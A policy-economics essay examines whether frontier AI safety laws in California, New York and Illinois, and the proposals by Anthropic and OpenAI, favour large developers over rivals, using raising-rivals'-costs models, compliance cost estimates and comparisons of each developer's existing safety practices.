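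A startup can also have several billion dollars in the bank. A new laboratory competing with Anthropic might spend $1 billion a year on research before it sells anything, and Anthropic's test would cover it as soon as it trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. This laboratory is a bigger competitive threat to Anthropic than a ten-person software firm is. But exempting it would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because it can afford to comply and, if the warnings about frontier models are right, is among the firms most able to build a dangerous one.

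A revenue threshold also affects firms that are about to cross it. Suppose the fuller duties cost $5 million a year, and a frontier developer with revenue of $499 million could sell another $3 million in services. The sale would take it over the $500 million threshold and leave it at least $2 million worse off that year. A company that expects to double its revenue would make the sale anyway, but one growing slowly might postpone it until January or sign a smaller contract. Since $5 million is only 1% of this firm's revenue, the effect is probably modest unless the duties cost much more than that.

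The statutes make the increase in duties at the threshold slightly less abrupt. California uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the fuller duties in 2028. Illinois requires an annual audit, but not until 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The House draft adds duties in two stages, at $50 million and $500 million. But any delay has a drawback for the public, because a developer that grows as fast as Anthropic did could become very large before the duties begin.

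The affiliate clause also affects acquisitions. Suppose a small laboratory has a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue of $40 million. If a supermarket chain with sales of $10 billion buys control of it, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer and the new owner has to set up a compliance department, which Google, as the buyer, would already have. The law therefore makes the laboratory slightly more valuable to a company that already complies than to an outsider, which could help incumbents absorb their challengers. The clause applies only where there is control, so a minority investment would not trigger it. These effects follow from the wording, but the laws are too new for anyone to have measured them.

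Legislators could not simply leave affiliates out, because a developer could then put its models in one company and its sales in another, and the company that trained the models would never reach $500 million in revenue.

### Cheaper training and a fixed line

A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover smaller firms, as Ball warned, partly because computation gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million today and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. The same run would cost about $17 million after five years and less than $3 million after ten. By then the largest training runs would probably use far more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

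Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count models, and one company can train a dozen. The number of models above a threshold can grow quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first above the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30. In a study of future model counts, Epoch AI concluded that regulators will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

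A cost threshold slows this expansion. The sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, amended it to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million worth of computation. If the price of computation fell as in the example above, $100 million would buy about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years, so the effective compute threshold would rise without further amendment. A revenue threshold excludes small firms however cheaply they can train models, but inflation gradually lowers it in real terms if the dollar amount is fixed. Anthropic's proposal would adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, while SB 53 has no such adjustment.

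Better training methods create the opposite problem because they let developers get the same ability from less computation. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It belonged to a new generation of models that improve when given more computing time per question, which training compute does not measure. A fixed threshold can therefore cover mediocre models from small firms while missing efficient, dangerous ones.

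LawAI, a legal research institute, still considers compute thresholds an effective tool if legislators pair them with other tests and a capable body keeps them up to date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and ARI wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold at fixed intervals. Whoever can change the criteria will decide which rivals the rule covers, so developers will have a reason to keep lobbying after the law passes.

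Anthropic and ARI both expect to eventually replace compute thresholds with a test of what models can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act already defines frontier models this way, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A capability test matches the danger more closely than compute does, but a developer may not know whether the rule covers its model until training ends. The developer might also avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new duties.

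### Regulating the company instead of the model

That last objection comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, who think legislators should mostly stop trying to define dangerous models. They would cover the large companies that develop frontier AI. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House's science office.)

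They first argue that computation is hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count this, along with failed runs that engineers restart from an earlier point. If states decided differently, a model could be above the threshold in one and below it in another. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them exempt, and regulators would have to investigate how developers trained their models just to establish whom the law covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do, and think spending is easier for a legislator to follow.

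They also argue that some of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would exceed a compute threshold alone. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A pharmaceutical company's mistakes cannot usually make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs individually.

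A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. If models well behind the frontier become capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, companies spending far less than $1 billion could be dangerous, and the rule would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good proposal for this situation, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

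Anthropic's June proposal partly follows this approach. To be covered, a company must meet a $1 billion threshold for research spending and have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The state laws also combine two tests, one for the model's compute and one for the company's revenue.

A spending test is poorly suited to a developer that wants to hold back low-cost competitors, because the less a rival spends, the more likely it is to be exempt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all be above $1 billion. A Chinese laboratory that produced a comparable model on a much smaller budget would be exempt from Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, and also from Anthropic's if its AI revenue stayed below $500 million.

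## Why a rule that binds its proposer can still protect it

Amodei's reply that the rules he supports apply mostly to frontier companies suggests a further defence of Anthropic, which is that a frontier company would hardly ask for a rule that costs it money unless it thought the public needed one. Lawyers for the American oil industry made a similar argument around 1980. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, suspected the largest oil companies of buying too much crude oil to raise its price and squeeze independent petrol sellers. The lawyers answered that it made no sense for their clients to raise their own costs. David Scheffman, an FTC economist on the case, later showed that raising their own costs could make sense for such companies.

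### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing is expensive, because the company with the most customers loses money fastest, and the reward may never come. A company that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to wait for them to give up, because they immediately sell less or charge more, so it can take some of their customers or raise its own price. Salop and Scheffman thought rules could do this very cheaply, and wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

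The strategy can also work when it costs the company a lot. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's account of a wage agreement that covered the whole American coal industry. Large mines paid the higher wages too, but they relied more on machines, so their costs rose less than those of small mines.

Salop and Scheffman's test is to hold the company's output fixed and see whether the market price rises by more than the company's average cost. If it does, the company earns more on every unit. They worked this out for a market with one dominant company and many small rivals, none of which can influence the price alone. Rearranged slightly, their condition for the dominant company to gain is

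rise in rivals' unit cost > rise in its own average cost × (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s)).

Here ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, s is the percentage by which the small rivals would expand their output in response to the same rise, and σ is the dominant company's share of the market. If ε and s are both 1, the rivals' costs must rise by more than three times as much as the dominant company's when it has half the market, and by more than 101 times as much when it has 99%.

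The last figure matters for the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups. Rivals that sell very little barely affect the price, so a large developer gains almost nothing today by making them less efficient. Its motive would have to be worry that they might become serious competitors later.

### The arithmetic with two firms

Frontier developers are few and large, so each of them can affect the price. The simplest model of such a market has two firms, which each decide how much to sell while taking the other's output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Suppose the price is a minus the firms' total output. The proposer sells q1 units at a cost of c1 each, and the rival sells q2 at a cost of c2 each. The proposer's profit is its margin times its sales:

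(a − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1.

For any given q2, the proposer does best by selling q1 = (a − c1 − q2)/2. The rival does best by selling q2 = (a − c2 − q1)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

q1 = (a − 2c1 + c2)/3.

The proposer's margin equals its output, so its profit is its output squared, ((a − 2c1 + c2)/3)². In this formula, the proposer's unit cost, c1, has twice the weight of the rival's, c2, and the opposite sign. The proposer therefore gains from a rule that raises the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

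The table shows what happens when a is 100 and both firms start with unit costs of 40.

| Rise in unit costs | Proposer's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| 2 for both | 374 | 374 | 61.33 |
| 2 for the proposer, 4 for the rival | 400 | 324 | 62 |
| 2 for the proposer, 6 for the rival | 427 | 278 | 62.67 |
| 2 for the proposer, rival exempt | 348 | 427 | 60.67 |

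When the rule raises the proposer's unit cost by 2 and its rival's by 6, the proposer spends about 41 on compliance but still ends up 27 better off. The rival ends up 122 worse off, and customers pay more. The multiple of two comes from the rival's response. If the proposer kept selling 20 units, the rival would respond to its cost increase of 6 by selling 3 fewer. The price would then rise by 3, more than the 2 that the rule adds to the proposer's unit cost.

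With more firms, the proposer can gain from a smaller gap between its rivals' cost increases and its own. In the same model with five equal firms, it gains if its four rivals' unit costs each rise more than 1.25 times as much as its own. But if the rule falls harder on only one of the four, that firm's costs must again rise more than twice as much as the proposer's, and the other three share the benefit without having lobbied for the rule.

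A proposer can also gain without hurting anyone. Suppose the rule raises both firms' unit costs by 2 but reassures customers, who become willing to pay 5 more for any given quantity. Each firm would then earn 441. A developer that expected this would have a selfish reason to want the rule, and so would its rival.

The strategy fails if customers can easily buy elsewhere, because then the price cannot rise. A developer that made its American rivals more expensive might send their customers to Chinese models, unless the rule also kept those models out. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the small rivals' profits can even rise if the price goes up by more than their costs do.

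The oil investigation failed because the facts didn't support the theory. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins recall that the companies' documents expressed many worries about the independents and hinted at ways to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them their surplus. Scheffman concluded that one should check the basic facts of an industry before building a theory about it. He and Higgins also admit that the theory does little to distinguish a strategy of raising rivals' costs from ordinary competition, which routinely disadvantages rivals.

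### When a fixed cost drives a rival out

The condition above concerns unit costs. A duty to screen every answer a model gives would raise them, because the developer pays for screening each time someone uses the model. An audit or a safety framework costs about the same however much the developer sells, so it gives neither firm a reason to change its price or output. A fixed cost of 100 would therefore cut each firm's profit from 400 to 300 without protecting either firm.

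The outcome is different if the cost is large enough to make a firm leave the market. Suppose the rule costs each firm 420. Each was earning 400, so each now loses 20. If the rival leaves, the proposer has the market to itself and sells 30 units at a price of 70. It earns 900 before paying for the rule and 480 after, which is 80 more than it earned without the rule.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that this can happen in many kinds of market, even if the proposer's fixed costs rise by more than its rival's or the rival is more efficient. In the example, the strategy can work for fixed costs between 225 and 500. Below 225, the rival could make money even if the proposer produced as much as a monopolist would. Between 225 and 400, both firms could survive, so the rival leaves only if it expects the proposer to produce a monopolist's output. Above 500, the proposer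 would be better off with its competitor and no rule.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is the one to leave, although the two firms are identical and either could go first. Hviid and Olczak reply that a firm would not ask for such a cost if it planned to quit, so its rival should conclude that it means to stay. This is less convincing when the rival has other sources of money. Google could support an unprofitable AI business from advertising for years, and OpenAI's investors already tolerate enormous losses. The result also requires that a firm can avoid the cost by leaving. If it has already spent the money, it may prefer to stay and lose a little. Hviid and Olczak add that the firms might all stay but compete less fiercely so that they can all cover the cost.

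The number of competitors matters too. Five identical firms in this market would earn 100 each. A cost just above 100 would drive one out, but the four survivors would earn only about 44 each after paying it. The proposer would gain from the rule only if it drove out at least three of its four rivals.

However, that calculation assumes the firms had no fixed costs before the rule. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that a leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, which already pushes the market toward a few producers. Suppose each of the five firms pays 80 for training and keeps a profit of 20. A rule that costs each firm 21 would be enough to drive one out, and the other four would then earn 43 each, more than double what they earned before. A modest cost can therefore protect incumbents if their rivals are barely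 breaking even and have nobody to cover their losses. High fixed costs might also make AI more concentrated without any new rules, so a merger or bankruptcy after a rule takes effect would not be proof that the rule caused it.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

Published estimates of what AI rules cost are rough, and many come from people with a position on the rules. Most of the European ones cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, so they are of little use for frontier models. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the AI Act, calculated that the original proposal would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

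ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) describes a dispute behind the Center's figure. Its author, Ben Mueller, included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left this cost out of their impact assessment because they thought most companies making AI already had such a system. Startups are less likely to have one than large companies, so Mueller's method may be a better fit for startups and the Commission's for large companies.

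The Commission's assessment also cannot show whether small firms bear a heavier relative burden. According to Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), the Commission calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, which assumes that costs grow in line with sales. Intellera instead modelled a typical smaller provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. If such a firm had to pay the full €400,000 in one year, it would spend 1.7% of its revenue, equivalent to about 12% of its research budget.

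The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the Act then under negotiation would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter requirements, but it says it made very conservative assumptions. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. If a developer invested €50 million in a model, the top of The Future Society's range would be €670,000.

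American estimates are scarcer, and there seems to be no comparable figure for SB 53 or the annual audits that Illinois will require. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read an earlier version of the RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. That version required regular outside audits, which the amended Act does not, so the estimates are for a somewhat different law. Even at $395 an hour, a market rate for outside software engineers that Rinehart used elsewhere, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.1 million.

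There is reason to distrust chatbots' estimates of compliance work, but official estimates are poor too. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, looked at a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or roughly $34,000 at a lawyer's hourly wage. Three industry groups said this was far too low. The chatbots' first-year estimates for the same rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. In 2018, government auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

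The next table shows four of these costs as a share of revenue for three developers. The large one earns 10 billion a year, as Anthropic did in 2025. The second earns 500 million, the threshold in the state laws, and the small one earns 20 million. Each revenue figure is in the same currency as the cost it is compared with. The audit price is the one Erickson made up for his column, since there is no better figure.

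| Cost in one year | Large developer | Developer at the threshold | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk system, high estimate (€400,000) | 0.004% | 0.08% | 2% |
| EU general-purpose model, high estimate (€670,000) | 0.007% | 0.13% | 3.4% |
| Early RAISE bill, high estimate ($1.1 million) | 0.01% | 0.22% | 5.5% |
| Erickson's hypothetical audit ($5 million) | 0.05% | 1% | 25% |

In every row, the small developer's share of revenue is 500 times the large developer's because both face the same cost but the small developer earns less. In practice, a small developer has fewer models to test and would pay less, and the American state laws would exempt it from most of these duties. The figures are also gross costs, so a developer that already does the work would have a smaller added burden than the table shows.

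At these prices, compliance work alone is very unlikely to drive out a company at the threshold. Even the hypothetical audit would cost only 1% of its revenue, and investors willing to fund billions in losses would not pull out over $5 million. Erickson's argument holds only if a rule covers much smaller firms or imposes costs these estimates leave out, such as lost sales during a delay or a product the developer has to withdraw.

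### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows what a costly rule can do to competition. In *Privacy & Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising, before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%.

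Google and Facebook had to obey the GDPR like everyone else, yet the vendors they owned gained relative share. Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that use personal data, where one would expect a privacy law to have an effect. The researchers found that the consent requests websites began showing visitors did not explain the increase.

The mechanism differed from the one in the models above because the websites chose which suppliers to drop. An earlier version by Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing greater penalties dropped more suppliers. A website owner who fears a fine for a supplier's mistake has good reason to stay with a famous supplier. A bank choosing an AI model might do the same if the law made it answerable for the model's failures. The frontier laws in California and New York place their duties on the developer, so the bank has less reason to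 worry.

Vendor use and concentration across the whole market had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the change lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. The study counted the vendors on each website but did not measure profits or closures. A small vendor could lose customers and survive, and Google could take a larger share of a smaller market without earning more. The GDPR also applies to businesses of every size, while the American frontier laws put most of their duties on a handful of very large ones. The study is therefore decent evidence that a law can favour the big firms it binds, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI.

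### Exemptions, fines and shared tests

A legislature can remove much of this advantage by exempting small rivals. In the last row of the two-firm table, the rule adds 2 to the proposer's unit cost and nothing to the rival's, and the proposer is 52 worse off. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warned against relying on developer size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. An exemption for small firms also doesn't help a large competitor that is behind on safety work, like the laggard in the earlier example.

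Fines that grow with revenue are another remedy, but they solve a different problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation and New York's as $3 million for repeat violations. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion, which might barely notice it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum fines by nine-tenths, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 7% of global revenue for the worst violations.

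Scaling the fine makes the law bind large developers more tightly, but it doesn't help a small developer that obeys the law, because the cost of obeying stays the same. The GDPR study suggests that scaling could even hurt small developers. If the fines also apply to business customers, the largest customers will have the most to lose and may avoid little-known suppliers.

Legislators can also scale supervision fees to developers' revenue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of the state office that oversees them, but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and supervises five developers. Equal shares would cost each developer $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for one at the threshold and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. If the shares were proportional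 to revenue, every developer would pay the same percentage.

Shared testing deals with fixed costs more directly. In the fixed-cost example, each firm pays 420 for its own tests. If a single laboratory could test for both firms for 420 in total, each would pay 210. That is below the 225 at which the rival might leave, so both would stay and earn 190. If the government paid, both would keep their 400. A developer that hoped to drive its rival out would dislike either arrangement, so a developer's attitude to shared or public testing is some evidence of what it wants from the rule.

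Developers can share only some of the work of complying with a rule. A public laboratory could design a test for dangerous biological knowledge once and give it to everyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers should need official approval for their most powerful models, recommends that agencies and firms improve such tests and look for ways to reduce the overhead of regulation. But each developer would still have to run the test on its own model and fix any problems it found, and the repairs could easily cost more than the test.

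## Writing developers' existing safety practices into law

When a law requires what its proposer already does, the added burden falls on covered competitors that do less. The American frontier AI laws fit this description, as their sponsors largely acknowledged. California's legislature declared in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word.

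How much each company had to change depends on the duty. The three state laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published in June 2026 overlap heavily with that template.

| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
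| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on risks | With each new model | With each new model | With each new model | With each notably riskier model, and every six months overall | Yes, timing not specified |
| Report of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Yes, deadline not specified |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
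| Compulsory outside check | No | No | Annual audit of compliance | Regular review of risks | Annual audit of compliance |

### Who already did what

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and obey a framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. All five leading American developers had already published some version of such a framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, Google its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and finished it in August. None of them had to start from nothing, though a company with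 a thin framework had more to add. The law changed the legal status of these documents for all five, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine.

Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model, including trivial facts such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing all this meets the requirement, and Anthropic and OpenAI already published one with most major releases. Google, however, let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks in the spring of 2025 before it published a model card. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card and published one the following month. OpenAI skipped the card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model,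 and Meta's card for Llama 4 dealt with catastrophic risks only briefly.

This duty therefore required the most from xAI and Google, which mainly had to finish their paperwork sooner. That costs little if the tests are ready. If they are not, the company has to delay the model's release, and the lost sales could far exceed the cost of writing the report.

None of the five had been sending accident reports to a state emergency office, so each needed a new procedure. The expense is probably small because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic would drop that condition and require a report of any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. OpenAI would also include unauthorised access to sensitive weights, but its blueprint limits the duty to incidents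 "involving deployed models". In the state laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. If Congress copied that definition, a developer might not have to report an accident with an unreleased model, even though the state laws cover such accidents.

California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. OpenAI had already been forced in 2024 to abandon exit agreements that threatened the shares of former employees who criticised it, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's framework already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. Outsiders know less about the internal channels at Google, Meta and xAI, so it is hard to say how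 much those companies had to change.

The annual audit goes furthest beyond existing practice. California and New York require a developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so it can use very few. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law contained an audit requirement and whistleblower protection, but the final version omitted them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois will require audits from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read everything the developer redacted from its public documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but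 may redact parts of it.

None of the five is known to have published an audit of this kind before. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year, so its written commitments were already closer to the requirement. OpenAI asked Congress to require an annual compliance audit a month before the governor of Illinois signed the bill, though it did not already perform one. The theory that developers only ask for what they already do cannot explain that request, although an audit would cost very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

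The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer obeys the Act and follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. A developer with vague commitments should therefore find the audit easier to pass than one that has promised specific tests by specific dates. Critics usually accuse developers of proposing rules that mainly burden their rivals, but this audit most burdens the company that has promised the most.

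Anthropic instead proposes that developers certify their own compliance once a year, and that an independent evaluator examine their risk reports and say publicly whether it disagrees with them. These reports would assess the danger from all of a developer's models together. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that California and New York already required frameworks and system cards, and it presented risk reports and independent evaluators as the next step. But Anthropic had already made risk reports part of its own policy in February, so its competitors OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would have to adopt a format it had designed for itself.

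This duty fits the critics' charge better than the others here, but writing two reports a year would hardly weaken any of those four companies.

Comparing the state laws only with voluntary practice also exaggerates what they add, because companies that sell in Europe already have legal duties there. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's accompanying code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the Act binds both anyway. All five companies would therefore have to do much of this work even without the state laws. The state laws mainly add a requirement to publish, since the European reports go largely to regulators, and they give an American attorney general the power to sue.

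### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so it is the only one of the three with any record of compliance yet.

Anthropic prepared for SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This division could matter a great deal, because the fine is for breaking the framework that the law requires. A company can fill that framework with things it is certain to do and put its bolder promises in a voluntary policy. But a court might not accept the separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy seems to fit that definition too.

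In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows that this part of the law may be difficult to enforce, because the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company had misread a document it wrote itself and could have worded differently.

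Missed or late reports to the state are hard for outsiders to detect because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymised information about incidents each year from January 2027. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and SB 53 sets none for frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, although they must also report incidents.

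### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Even if these laws mostly copy existing practice, supporters can argue that they stop the proposer, as well as its rivals, from abandoning that practice later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became a test of this argument less than two months after SB 53 took effect. For years, the policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

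SB 53 did not prevent this. A large developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. New York's law has the same clause, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315. The 30 days run from the change, so the public may learn of a weaker policy only after the company has begun to follow it. If the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, the company may not even have had to justify the change.

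| Commitment | Could a large developer drop it under the state laws? | Could it under Anthropic's June proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | No |
| Follow the framework currently in force | No | No |
| Publish test results with a new model | No | No, if the model is notably riskier than earlier ones |
| Publish a risk report every six months | Yes | No |
| Keep a particular definition of a dangerous model | Yes | Yes |
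| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | Yes, but a regulator might be able to block the model |

The laws therefore require developers to publish their frameworks and explain changes to them, but let developers change what they have promised. They do constrain a company that breaks a promise before changing it. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to stop training when a model passes a certain test. The model passes on 1 March, training continues, and the developer deletes the requirement on 20 March. It has broken its own framework for 19 days and could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California. If it had deleted the requirement on 1 March, it would only have had to publish an explanation by the end of the month.

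If pausing for a month would cost a developer $600 million in sales, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to keep its word. The law may instead encourage developers to promise less, because writing "we will pause" creates a legal risk that writing "we will consider appropriate measures" avoids. New York's law may limit this a little because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. California's law does not include those words.

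Anthropic's June proposal would not have held the pledge in place either. It would require developers to follow their frameworks and describe how they change them, but it would not dictate what the frameworks contain. However, some of its enforcement options would let the government stop a developer from releasing further models if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic was asking for a restraint that would also apply to its competitors, four months after it gave up a promise to restrain itself regardless of what they did.

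That sequence fits Amodei's argument that no company can sustain caution on its own. A critic can reply that Anthropic gave up a commitment that bound only itself, then asked for one that would also bind its rivals. Both descriptions are accurate. The February change shows that Anthropic cannot be assumed to keep its precautions voluntarily, so a strict law could add to the company's own burden.

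### Preemption as part of the price

OpenAI wants states to agree on common rules first, and Congress then to adopt those rules nationally and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. It calls this "reverse federalism"; usually, a federal law sets the pattern and states adapt to it. OpenAI describes the requirements of the three existing laws as a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint".

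Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants other states to copy the existing laws closely. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says states should copy the provisions on published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that additions could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of conflicting rules. He recommends whistleblower protection only at the federal level. He also thinks states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

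Lehane says a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at startups and small companies. This argument is weak against the existing laws, because their thresholds exempt almost all startups, but it is stronger as a warning about laws other states might pass.

Duplicate paperwork is a minor cost for OpenAI. If ten more states passed similar laws, each requiring $100,000 a year in filings and fees, a developer would pay another $1 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 0.2% for one with $500 million, so federal preemption would save the smaller company more relative to its size.

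Legislators can also reduce duplication without preempting state law. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own Act, but only if those rules required audits at least as strict as its own. If OpenAI's only concern were duplicate paperwork, clauses like these would solve most of the problem.

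Preemption's larger benefit is protection from laws that states have not yet passed. A future legislature might raise the fines to a percentage of revenue, specify which tests a developer must run, or forbid it to weaken its framework without permission. New York's new AI office can already consider additional reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. A federal law that replaced all state regulation of the subject would probably end that power too. OpenAI would accept annual audits and other federal duties in exchange for certainty that no state would demand more on frontier safety.

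The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes that preemption of state laws could take effect as soon as a bill passed, whereas the federal duties OpenAI proposes depend on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that do not exist yet. In the meantime, developers might face no working state or federal law. OpenAI wants the new federal evaluations introduced gradually, but its blueprint does not say that preemption should wait for them. A bill could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

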